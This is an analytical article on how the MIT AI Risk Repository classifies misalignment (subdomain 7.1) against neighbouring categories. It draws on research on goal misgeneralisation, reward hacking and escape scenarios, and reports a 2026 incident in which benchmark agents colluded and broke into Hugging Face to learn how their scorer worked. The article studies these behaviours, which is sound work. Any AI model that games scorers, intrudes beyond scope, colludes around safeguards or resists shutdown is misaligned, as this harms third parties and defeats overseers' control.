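# Where misalignment ends in the MIT AI Risk Repository: subdomain 7.1 and the categories it overlaps

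## How the repository puts a risk into one category

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of ways AI could cause harm, as described in published work. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it. They collect frameworks (lists and classifications of AI risk by academics, companies and public bodies), copy out each risk that a framework describes, and classify it under a common scheme of seven domains and 24 subdomains.

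Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers misalignment, which means an AI system acting on goals or values that conflict with those of its designers, its users or people generally. It is hard to see where the subdomain ends. An AI system that gives a user false information might be pursuing its own goal, making a mistake or following a scammer's instructions, and the repository has a different subdomain for each. Anyone who files a risk, or reads a chart of how many risks fall under 7.1, has to know how the researchers choose a subdomain.

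In *The AI risk repository*, published in the journal *Patterns*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project to which the repository belongs, announced Version 4 in its *Repository Update* on 4 December 2025 and still listed it as the latest version in August 2026.

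Each of the 1,725 entries is a category or subcategory in a framework, so a risk that appears in three frameworks makes three entries. For example, three of the 74 documents are by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and contain near-identical risks. The team also left out documents about a single type of risk, so a paper only about deceptive AI would not qualify. Subdomain 7.1 therefore mostly covers misalignment as broad surveys of AI risk describe it, although the repository includes one long survey of alignment research.

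### Two taxonomies and where they came from

Each risk gets two sets of labels. One set, the Causal Taxonomy, records how the risk comes about, under three headings. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action. Intent is whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each heading also has a third level, "Other", for risks that are unclear or straddle the first two.

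The repository's definition of intent covers the goals of AI systems as well as those of people. If a framework describes an AI system that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, the coder can mark the entity as AI and the intent as intentional.

The Domain Taxonomy is the scheme of seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team built both of the repository's taxonomies by "best-fit framework synthesis". In this method, researchers choose the published taxonomy that best suits their purpose and sort the collected risks into it. They then work out what the risks that don't fit have in common, change the taxonomy to make room for them, and repeat the process until everything relevant has a place. The method is quick, but Slattery and colleagues admit that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens" on all the later material.

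The team developed the Causal Taxonomy from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI. The coders found his heading "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that a gun used to kill someone is not an actor, so the team adopted the neutral term "entity".

For the Domain Taxonomy they started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. It has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. None of the six has room for a system that is itself unsafe. The supplement by Slattery and colleagues records what happened next:

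- In the first round one author sorted 100 risks. The commonest misfits concerned system safety, failures and limitations, or the security of AI systems. The team added a seventh domain, and 7.1 appeared in it under the name it still has.
- In the second round the same author sorted another 100, and the team reworded labels so that they would fit AI systems other than language models. Lethal autonomous weapons, which had briefly had a subdomain of their own in domain 7, lost it. They now sit in domain 4, with malicious use.
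- In the third round the author sorted the remaining 577. The team then wrote short definitions of all the subdomains and split dangerous capabilities off from 7.1 as a new 7.2.

In that last round, the short definitions came after one person had already sorted 777 risks, so they describe the existing groups at least as much as they determine what belongs in them. This order is part of how the method works, but it is a reason not to read the definitions as strict rules.

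Slattery and colleagues also moved autonomous weapons from domain 7 to malicious use, because in most cases they attribute the risk to purposeful decisions by the humans in charge. They grant that such weapons can cause unintended harm through lack of robustness or loss of control. The risk of a weapon escaping its operator's control could have stayed in domain 7 on equally good grounds.

### The definitions

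Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Goal misgeneralisation is when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, including that it is a model and whether anyone is monitoring or testing it.

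| Subdomain | What belongs there, according to Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against ethical standards or human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". Humans may introduce the conflict during development, for instance through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. The system may then use dangerous capabilities to seek power, spread copies of itself or reach other goals. |
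| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Systems that develop, access or receive abilities that "increase their potential to cause mass harm", such as deception, persuasion, cyber-offence, weapons development and situational awareness. |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", with the worst consequences in critical uses or where the task calls for moral reasoning. |
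| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Difficulty in understanding or explaining how a system decides, which breeds mistrust and makes it hard to enforce standards, hold anyone accountable or correct errors. |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", leaving users with false beliefs and sometimes with physical, emotional or material harm. |
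| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People using AI for large disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, censorship or propaganda, in order to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People using AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, or to cause mass harm with them. |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | People using AI "to gain a personal advantage over others", for example by cheating, impersonation, blackmail or fake sexual imagery. |

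The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, the reverse of the paper. A filing that gives only "4.2" is therefore ambiguous, and including the title would show which category is meant.

The page's wording for 7.1 also reverses cause and effect. On the page, misaligned behaviours "may result from" an AI using dangerous capabilities, where the paper has "may result in". The paper's wording is almost certainly right, because it agrees with the supplement's longer description, in which already misaligned systems acquire and use such capabilities to escape control.

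### One coder, one category

Three authors coded the risks by comparing each risk's description with the definitions and assigning it a category. A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where that seemed useful. The reviewer was to code the risk as the source presented it, without adding an interpretation or inferring intent. If a framework's description is only that "AI becomes dangerous", for example, the reviewer should leave the intent unspecified, even if it seems obvious. Someone coding a new risk by the same rules has to ignore anything they know about it that the description leaves out.

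Slattery and colleagues had not run a formal validation study of how they assigned risks to subdomains. The high agreement they report between reviewers, 21 of 23 records in one trial and full agreement in another, was only on whether a document belonged in the review.

The last rule creates the boundary problem. When a risk is relevant to several domains or subdomains, the coder puts it in the "single most relevant category". Yet the same paper describes the domains as "not mutually exclusive" and adds that many risks span more than one. Its example is AI-generated disinformation, which could belong to domain 3 (misinformation) or domain 4 (malicious actors and misuse). A few paragraphs later, the paper uses the same example to illustrate a risk that gets only one category.

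The two statements are just about compatible, because the categories overlap as ideas but the database records only one per risk. The disinformation case is easy to categorize. Subdomain 3.1 covers what systems do inadvertently, and the supplement separates it from cases where humans set out to cause harm, so the intent to harm puts this risk in 4.1. Other pairs of subdomains have no single fact that decides between them so easily.

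Under this rule, a risk that fits two subdomains loses its second label. The Causal Taxonomy puts a risk that fits two levels into "Other", which keeps the ambiguity visible in the data, but the Domain Taxonomy has no "Other". A risk that is 60% misalignment and 40% dangerous capability is therefore coded the same as one that is all misalignment, and a risk with the proportions reversed is not counted in 7.1 at all. The count for 7.1 is the number of entries for which one reviewer thought misalignment was the best fit. The number that involve misalignment must be larger, but readers can't tell by how much from the published shares.

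### Why the overlap is built in

Better coders would not solve this problem, because the domains are defined by different criteria. Slattery and colleagues describe the Domain Taxonomy as sorting risks "by their effects", which is accurate for some domains. Domain 3, for example, is defined by the effect of people believing false things. Domain 4 is defined by who acts. Its subdomains all begin with somebody using an AI system for a bad purpose, and the effects range from a plagiarised essay to mass death. Subdomains 7.1 to 7.4 are defined by properties of the system, namely what it aims at, what it can do, how reliably it works and whether anyone can understand it.

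Suppose a police force sorted road accidents into "drunk drivers", "faulty brakes" and "broken legs". Each category is sensible, but one crash can easily involve all three. Asked to pick the most relevant category, an officer, a mechanic and a surgeon would each choose a different one, without any of them making a mistake.

Some of this came from the starting taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues separated misinformation from malicious use by whether the user intended harm, so their taxonomy already mixed categories based on effects with categories based on actors. Domain 7 then added a third principle, because it began as a category for risks that did not fit the first six domains. The definitions also overlap. As the paper describes 7.2, harm from dangerous capabilities can come through malicious humans, misaligned systems or system failure, which are covered by domain 4, 7.1 and 7.3 respectively.

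Slattery and colleagues observe that many earlier taxonomies put comprehensiveness ahead of mutual exclusivity, and theirs does too. That is probably the right choice for a database meant to hold every risk, but it leaves more work for the person putting a risk into one category.

### How large the categories are, and what their risks look like

The Causal Taxonomy can do some of that. The next table combines figures from three tables in the supplement. The first two columns of numbers give the size of each subdomain, and the last three show how its risks are classified under the Causal Taxonomy.

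| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents | Cause is an AI | Intentional | Cause is an AI and intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Own goals in conflict with human goals | 7% | 49% | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | 90% | 70% | 67% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | 66% | 5% | 3% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | 3% | 30% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
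| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance | 6% | 51% | 11% | 89% | 7% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 60% | 14% | 85% | 7% |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 5% | 37% | 6% | 82% | 0% |

(The zeros are blank cells in the supplement. The other shares in those rows already add up to 100%.)

The first row shows that 7.1 received 7% of the 1,506 risks that the team could place in a domain, or roughly 100 entries. Just under half of the documents contain at least one of them. The remaining figures in the row are shares of those entries. In 74% the source presents an AI system as the cause, in 52% it presents the risk as intentional, and in 51% it does both, so nearly all the risks in 7.1 that are presented as intentional are attributed to an AI system.

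In subdomain 4.2, 85% of the risks are intentional, but only 7% are intentionally caused by an AI; the intent is mostly human. In subdomain 7.3, an AI causes 66% of the risks, but almost never intentionally. So neither an AI cause nor intent is enough on its own to identify misalignment. The combination works much better, since only about a tenth of the risks in the whole database have both.

The repository's coders did not require evidence that an AI system intends harm before placing a risk in 7.1. The other 49% of its entries cover AI systems whose intent the source leaves unclear (17%), AI systems that cause harm unintentionally (6%), and risks that the source attributes to humans (8%) or to no one in particular (18%).

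These percentages measure how people write about risks, not how often the risks occur. They also depend partly on the definitions, since a category for people who misuse AI is bound to be classified as human and intentional. The figures for domain 7 are more informative because the titles of 7.3 and 7.4 don't rule out intent, yet the sources hardly ever mention it.

The profile separates 7.1 and 7.2 from everything else in the table, but it doesn't help separate them from each other. If anything, they are in the wrong order, since 7.1, which is named for an AI's goals, has a lower share of intentional AI action (51%) than 7.2, which is named for its abilities (67%).

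## Telling misaligned goals from dangerous capabilities and human misuse

The profiles of 7.1 and 7.2 look alike partly because the two subdomains began as one. Until the last round of coding, 7.1 covered both misaligned systems and the capabilities that would make them dangerous. Slattery and colleagues then decided to separate a system's behaviour, such as acting against the intent of its developers or users, from its capabilities, such as being able to persuade people or obtain weapons. They kept behaviour in 7.1 and moved capabilities to a new subdomain, 7.2.

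Slattery and colleagues don't describe how they then went back and divided the entries in 7.1, or what they did with entries about both.

### Why the two definitions still overlap

The definitions never came fully apart: 7.1 still mentions dangerous capabilities, and 7.2 still mentions misaligned systems.

The longer descriptions in the supplement overlap even more. The one for 7.1 includes an escape scenario in which every step relies on a capability. Situational awareness lets the system notice when nobody is watching, deception hides its goals, persuasion gets it resources, and the resources let it copy itself and resist shutdown. The description of 7.2 also includes situational awareness and deception, as "evasion skills" for getting around human oversight. But it is hard to see why a system would evade oversight unless it, or someone directing it, had a goal the overseers did not share.

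In one sentence of the supplement, Slattery and colleagues suggest that merely having dangerous capabilities might be enough for people to lose control of a system. Taken literally, this would undo the distinction between 7.1 and 7.2. Loss of control is the central fear for many people who worry about misalignment, and 7.2 would then cover it even when the system has no conflicting goal.

The sentence makes sense in two ways. First, control might mean being able to stop a system if necessary. In that sense, people lose control of a system once it is able to resist being stopped, even if it never does. Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 then remain separate, but a coder can no longer use the words "loss of control" to choose between them. Second, a capable enough system might seek power whatever its goal, because money and resources help with almost anything. Slattery and colleagues make a similar argument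 under 7.1. If this is right, highly capable systems tend to behave in misaligned ways, and the two subdomains describe two stages of one risk.

They cite two 2023 documents for the sentence, a review of the risks of artificial general intelligence by McLean and colleagues and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. The coders placed risks from both documents in 7.1 and none in 7.2. When they had to choose, they apparently considered the risks in even these sources for the capability argument closer to misalignment.

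### A test: ability, use and direction

The repository has no published tie-break for a risk that fits 7.1, 7.2 and domain 4. The questions below are an interpretation of its definitions, not one of its rules, and they work best in this order:

1. Does the description cover only what a system can do? If so, the risk belongs in 7.2. An example is a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, with nothing about who would use the skill or why.
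2. If the description includes a harmful act, did a person ask for that act? If so, it belongs in domain 4. A criminal who has a model write malware is a case for 4.2.
3. If nobody asked for it, was the system pursuing an aim that conflicts with what its designers or users wanted? If so, it belongs in 7.1. An example is an agent that breaks into a server, against its instructions, because the files there would help it finish a task.

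If the answer to all three is no, the likeliest explanation is a malfunction, which is a matter for 7.3.

Question 1 needs the word "only" because every harmful act requires an ability. Without it, a coder would put nearly every cyberattack and every rogue AI in 7.2. Question 2 has some support in the supplement, where Slattery and colleagues contrast a system that uses its capabilities "at the direction of a human" with one that uses them to gain resources or avoid shutdown.

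Most entries in the repository describe things that might happen, and the word "could" can make them ambiguous. "AI could deceive its overseers" might mean that the AI has the skill to deceive them or that it may actually do so. A stated purpose usually resolves the ambiguity. If the AI could deceive its overseers *in order to avoid shutdown*, the description includes both an act and an aim, so it belongs in 7.1. If the description leaves open who would use the ability, 7.2 is the better choice. For example, the supplement's description of 7.2 includes an AI that persuades people to transfer property to entities controlled by "the AI or its user", which leaves unclear whether the aim is the system's or the user's.

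The boundary with domain 4 is easier to draw in principle, but the repository's own examples don't always fit it. To illustrate 4.2, Slattery and colleagues mention a small pharmaceutical company that in 2022 used generative AI to design 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours. By the test, this example shows an ability rather than an attack or a plan for one, so it would fit better in 7.2. If a terrorist group had done the same thing to use the results, it would belong in 4.2.

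The word "malicious" in the title of domain 4 is also narrower than the domain's contents. The description of 4.2 includes states that build AI into conventional or nuclear weapons, and a defence ministry doing so would not consider itself malicious. For cyberattacks and weapons, asking whether a person directed the harmful use is more useful than asking whether that person was malicious. By that test, the repository keeps autonomous weapons in 4.2 as long as the people in charge of them choose the attack.

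Delegated tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to make as much money as it can, and the agent decides to break into a bank. The fraudster had bad intentions but did not ask for a break-in. If the fraudster would have welcomed the break-in, 4.2 seems right, since the agent was doing roughly what its user wanted. If an honest shopkeeper had given the same order, the break-in would conflict with the user's goals and belong in 7.1. The system does the same thing in both cases, so studying the system alone would not reveal the right category.

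### How a source's wording decides the code

The coders worked from descriptions, so two sources with similar worries can end up in different subdomains. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues, is a useful comparison with the overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Here is where the coders placed the risks from each:

| Document | 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 7.1 Own goals | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
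|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Yes | Yes | No |

Slattery and colleagues seem to have placed the two papers according to whether they cover what models can do (7.2) or what goals they might develop (7.1). They cite Shevlane and colleagues on the skills involved in deception, which are producing false statements that people find credible, predicting the effect on them, and choosing what to conceal. They also cite that paper on the skills that would help a model gain power, such as political strategy and knowledge of social dynamics. They cite the overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, along with five other documents, on ways a system's goals can go wrong, such as proxy gaming, where a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, and goal drift, where its goals change over time.

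The dangers these papers describe overlap a good deal. Slattery and colleagues even cite Shevlane and colleagues as one of five sources for the escape scenario under 7.1, although they classify none of that paper's risks there.

The coders gave every risk they took from Shevlane and colleagues the same causal codes, with an AI system as the cause and the outcome as intentional. Across the whole database, that combination is the best sign of misalignment, but here it appears with 7.2 and even with 4.2, a category for people using AI. This probably helps explain why 7.2 has a higher share of intentional AI action than 7.1. A source that lists skills such as deceiving, persuading and hacking describes the model as the actor, and each of those verbs implies intent. The causal codes therefore can't be used to check whether a coder chose correctly between 7.1 and 7.2.

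Two individual entries show the same difficulty. Both come from PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that reproduces entries from the repository. Its codes match the table Slattery and colleagues publish for whole documents, but a filing that depends on either entry should cite the repository's own database.

PromptRiskDB's *Safety* reproduces an entry from Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI. The entry begins with superhuman AI, power-seeking and shutdown evasion, which belong in 7.1. It also covers unforeseen capabilities, which suggest 7.2, and people using language models to plan biological attacks, which is 4.2. The repository codes the entry as 7.1, with an AI as the cause and the intent unclear. That is reasonable given how the entry begins, but it means the passage on biological weapons counts as misalignment. Other entries from the review are in 4.2, so its coverage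 of weapons is not entirely lost. None are in 7.2, so the subdomain figures don't reflect its mention of unforeseen capabilities.

PromptRiskDB's entry *Ethical Risks (Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future)* comes from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. It describes AI that acquires resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The entry doesn't mention a misaligned goal, and self-replication is one of the capabilities listed in 7.2. But the AI does these things without anyone directing it, and trying to seize control clearly conflicts with human goals. The test therefore places the entry in 7.1. The coders also chose 7.1, and marked the risk as intentional and caused by an AI.

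### Whether the split is worth keeping

The argument for separate subdomains is that misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities need different tests and remedies. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to break into a server by setting up a practice server and telling it to try. Testing whether it would do so unasked means watching what it does while it works on a different task, preferably when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Slattery and colleagues point out that systems may get capabilities from tools or from their users, so a developer can reduce a capability by withholding tools or restricting access. Withholding a tool doesn't change the system's goals. Making a model more obedient doesn't prevent misuse, because a perfectly obedient model with expert knowledge of weapons is dangerous if its user wants to cause harm.

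The argument for merging the two subdomains is that the worst outcomes require both misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. A system that seeks power but can't get it does limited harm, and one that could seize power but has no inclination to is safe for now. The two subdomains also overlap in the literature. By a count from the repository's table of documents, 17 of the 19 documents with at least one risk in 7.2 also have one in 7.1. The exceptions are a paper by Shevlane and colleagues and a 2024 framework by Schnitzer and colleagues. However, about half of the 35 documents with a risk in 7.1 have none in 7.2.

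If the two subdomains were merged, they would hold about 12% of all the risks that the team placed in a domain, more than any other subdomain. The largest subdomains now are exposure to toxic content and lack of robustness, at 8% each. But the merger would raise the number of documents only from 35 to 37, so the topic would look much larger without appearing to be discussed by many more authors.

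On balance, the split between misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities is worth keeping when classifying a risk, because the category affects who should deal with it. It is safer to add the two categories together when counting risks, because the 7% figure for 7.1 alone depends too much on whether authors happened to write about an AI's goals or its capabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

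In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident could arguably fit four subdomains: 4.2, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.6, which covers risks from several AI systems interacting.

The fullest independent account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into practice software through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about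 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could pass without doing the task. They already had a way to produce the required data but held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, also reports that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain access and infrastructure that the group could share.

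Subdomain 7.2 is the easiest to rule out. The models had a dangerous capability, which the benchmark was meant to measure, but in this incident they used that capability. A report from a month earlier warning that these models could break into a company's servers would have belonged in 7.2.

The incident doesn't fit 4.2, despite the word "cyberattacks" in that category's title, because 4.2 would require someone to have used AI to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did ask hundreds of agents to hack, but its instructions covered practice targets, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. OpenAI may well be to blame for weak precautions, but that is different from directing the attack.

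OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could exploit software, but the agents were aiming for a passing score. This is reward hacking, one of the causes of misalignment that the definition of 7.1 mentions. The definition covers any system that acts in conflict with the goals of its designers or users, wherever the system's own goal came from, so it applies even though OpenAI gave the agents the task. The title of 7.1 is narrower and suggests a goal that the system came up with by itself.

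The evidence for the motive is good but not perfect. METR relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records, and the reasons a model writes down may not fully explain its behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but a coder doesn't need to know that. Subdomain 7.1 depends on what a system is trying to do, and the agents' messages, reasoning and actions are all consistent on this point. A coder with only a headline about AI agents hacking Hugging Face could not answer question 2 or question 3.

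The main alternative to 7.1 is 7.6, multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues include collusion in this subdomain, and in the supplement they describe it as unwanted cooperation that lets agents get around safeguards. This closely matches what happened. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with plenty of time.

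The supplement also describes multi-agent risks as involving agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", but these agents were not individually safe. Many were already looking for ways to cheat when they came across the others. Agents would still have cheated without the message board, though perhaps there would have been no break-in on this scale. If they had not wanted to cheat, they would have had little reason to touch Hugging Face, however many of them were talking. So 7.1 is the better single label for the break-in, with 7.6 as a second label where a form allows one. 7.6 should come first in a report on the message board itself and how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate came to work together.

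## Telling misaligned goals from malfunction and opacity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left written reasoning about their goals. Most AI failures leave no such record, and in those cases the mismatch between the title and definition of 7.1 matters. The title describes an AI "pursuing its own goals", but the definition requires only a conflict with ethical standards or with human goals or values.

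Taken literally, the definition would cover almost every malfunction. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist it failed to detect acts against the goals of its designers and passengers, but nobody thinks it was trying to hit the cyclist. The title is more sensibly read as narrowing the definition, so that a risk belongs in 7.1 if the system was pursuing an outcome that people did not want, and in 7.3 if it failed without pursuing such an outcome. The repository has no such rule, but its coding roughly fits this reading. The source describes an AI causing harm unintentionally in half of the entries in 7.3, compared with 6% of those in 7.1.

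### Where 7.3 reaches into 7.1

Slattery and colleagues describe four situations that belong in 7.3. A system may lack a skill its task requires, face conditions unlike those in its training, or receive unusual or corrupted input, or its designers may have made an error. Of these, only corrupted input does not overlap with 7.1.

The missing skill can be moral reasoning. Slattery and colleagues include systems whose moral reasoning is out of date or has diverged from human values, such as a healthcare system that schedules patients efficiently but ignores justice. That system also fits the start of the definition of 7.1, which covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards. 7.3 fits better if the source describes a system that can't take justice into account, while 7.1 fits better if the system can tell what justice requires but still puts efficiency first, because then the problem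 is its goal.

Unfamiliar conditions are a harder case, because the definition of 7.1 includes misalignment caused by goal misgeneralisation, which only appears in such conditions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

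The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It kept its skills but didn't pursue the goal the researchers had intended. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor either one, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

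Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The contrast matches the two subdomains well, because an agent that falls into a pit on an unfamiliar level belongs in 7.3, while one that skillfully runs past the coin belongs in 7.1.

They also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of τ, the agent's sequence of situations and moves. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal. Its score, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ averaged over many possible goals, each weighted by its prior plausibility. The second is that τ came from a "device", a system that isn't optimising anything, and p_dev(τ) is the matching average over devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). This means the agent does badly by the designers' standard, and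 some goal explains its behaviour better than no goal does.

A coder can make the same comparison informally, even if the system isn't conscious, didn't invent its goal and means no harm.

There is still a case for 7.3, because Langosco and colleagues class goal misgeneralisation as a failure to generalise beyond the training conditions, and the remedy is the usual one for poor robustness, more varied training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper that replicated the CoinRun result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese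 had appeared across quite a large area.

The better argument is for 7.1, because the two kinds of failure differ in how much harm they can cause. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A risk classification should separate the two even if the same training data would fix both.

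### Reward hacking and design errors

In CoinRun the reward was right but the agent learned something else, whereas in reward hacking the agent learns what a faulty reward encourages. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to edit the tests. Nothing has broken, but a reward that can be earned this way is a design oversight, which Slattery and colleagues list under 7.3.

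A human mistake during design doesn't move a case from 7.1 to 7.3, because the definition of 7.1 allows for humans to introduce the conflict at that stage. The case belongs in 7.1 if the resulting system competently pursues the wrong goal. If the developer's error had only produced an agent that writes bad code, 7.3 would be correct.

"Addictive products", which Slattery and colleagues mention under 7.3 as a possible result of design errors, are harder to classify. For example, a video app's recommendation system might maximise viewing time until teenagers stop sleeping. If the company wanted satisfied viewers and used viewing time as a stand-in, this is reward hacking and belongs in 7.1. If the company simply wanted viewing time, the system is working as designed. It still conflicts with its users' goals, which the definition of 7.1 covers, but the goal is the company's and not the system's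 own. Subdomain 5.1, on overreliance and unsafe use, covers emotional dependence on AI and would describe the harm better than 7.1 or 7.3.

### What the system knows

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify the risks differently, as misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, whereas it makes a mistake if it doesn't realise it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

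They chose these groups because each needs different remedies. Developers address mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged deployment and automatic checks on the AI's actions. For misalignment, they also have to treat the system as a possible adversary and restrict and monitor what it can do, as a security team would with an untrusted employee.

The line looks clean until one reaches the footnote on "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. It covers a model with an "instinctive" bias, and a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. This avoids limiting misalignment to systems that scheme, but it also makes the test much harder to apply. Here is how some of the cases so far would come out, with the repository's column following the reading suggested above:

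| Case | Repository | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent overloads a line it doesn't know is faulty | 7.3 | Mistake |
| Game agent runs past the coin | 7.1 | Unclear; depends on whether a learned habit counts as knowledge |
| Coding agent edits the tests, aware that the developer would object | 7.1 | Misalignment |
| Model sincerely believes a harmful action is good | 7.1 or 7.3 | Misalignment |
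| Recommender maximises viewing time, as the company wanted | 5.1 | Not misalignment, since the developer intended it |

Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and are not a categorisation, so a filer shouldn't adopt their labels without changes. Records that a system recognised an action as unwanted and took it anyway are still a strong reason to choose 7.1. The absence of such records is a much weaker reason to choose 7.3, as the game agent example shows.

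The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not make this division in its main headings. Under "Malfunctions" it includes both reliability challenges, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The heading combines much of 7.3 with the most feared outcome of 7.1. This grouping is reasonable if the main purpose is to separate these risks from deliberate misuse, but anyone converting a risk register based on the report to the repository's categories needs to use the entries under the heading, because "Malfunctions" covers more than 7.3.

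### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A third approach is to look at whether a system fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

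The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time, so anyone who saw only one response could easily mistake it for a settled goal.

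Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, more of these failures would belong in the repository's subdomain 7.3 and fewer in 7.1.

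The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Bias isn't always misalignment, since a model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong may have learned a false fact. Error-incoherence is also a share, so it can rise while the model makes fewer errors of every kind. It doesn't measure how much damage the remaining consistent errors could do.

Hägele and colleagues believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. They split bias further into two gaps. The first is between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and would include the coin-runner. The second is between the training objective and what people intended, and would include the test-editing agent. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore no reason to expect less reward hacking, and they say research on it becomes relatively more important.

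Someone classifying a failure can first check whether anyone ran the task again. If the failure disappears on a second attempt, it probably belongs in 7.3. If it recurs in the same direction, it could belong in either 7.1 or 7.3, and the next thing to check is whether the system was competently working towards a goal.

### Opacity and concealment

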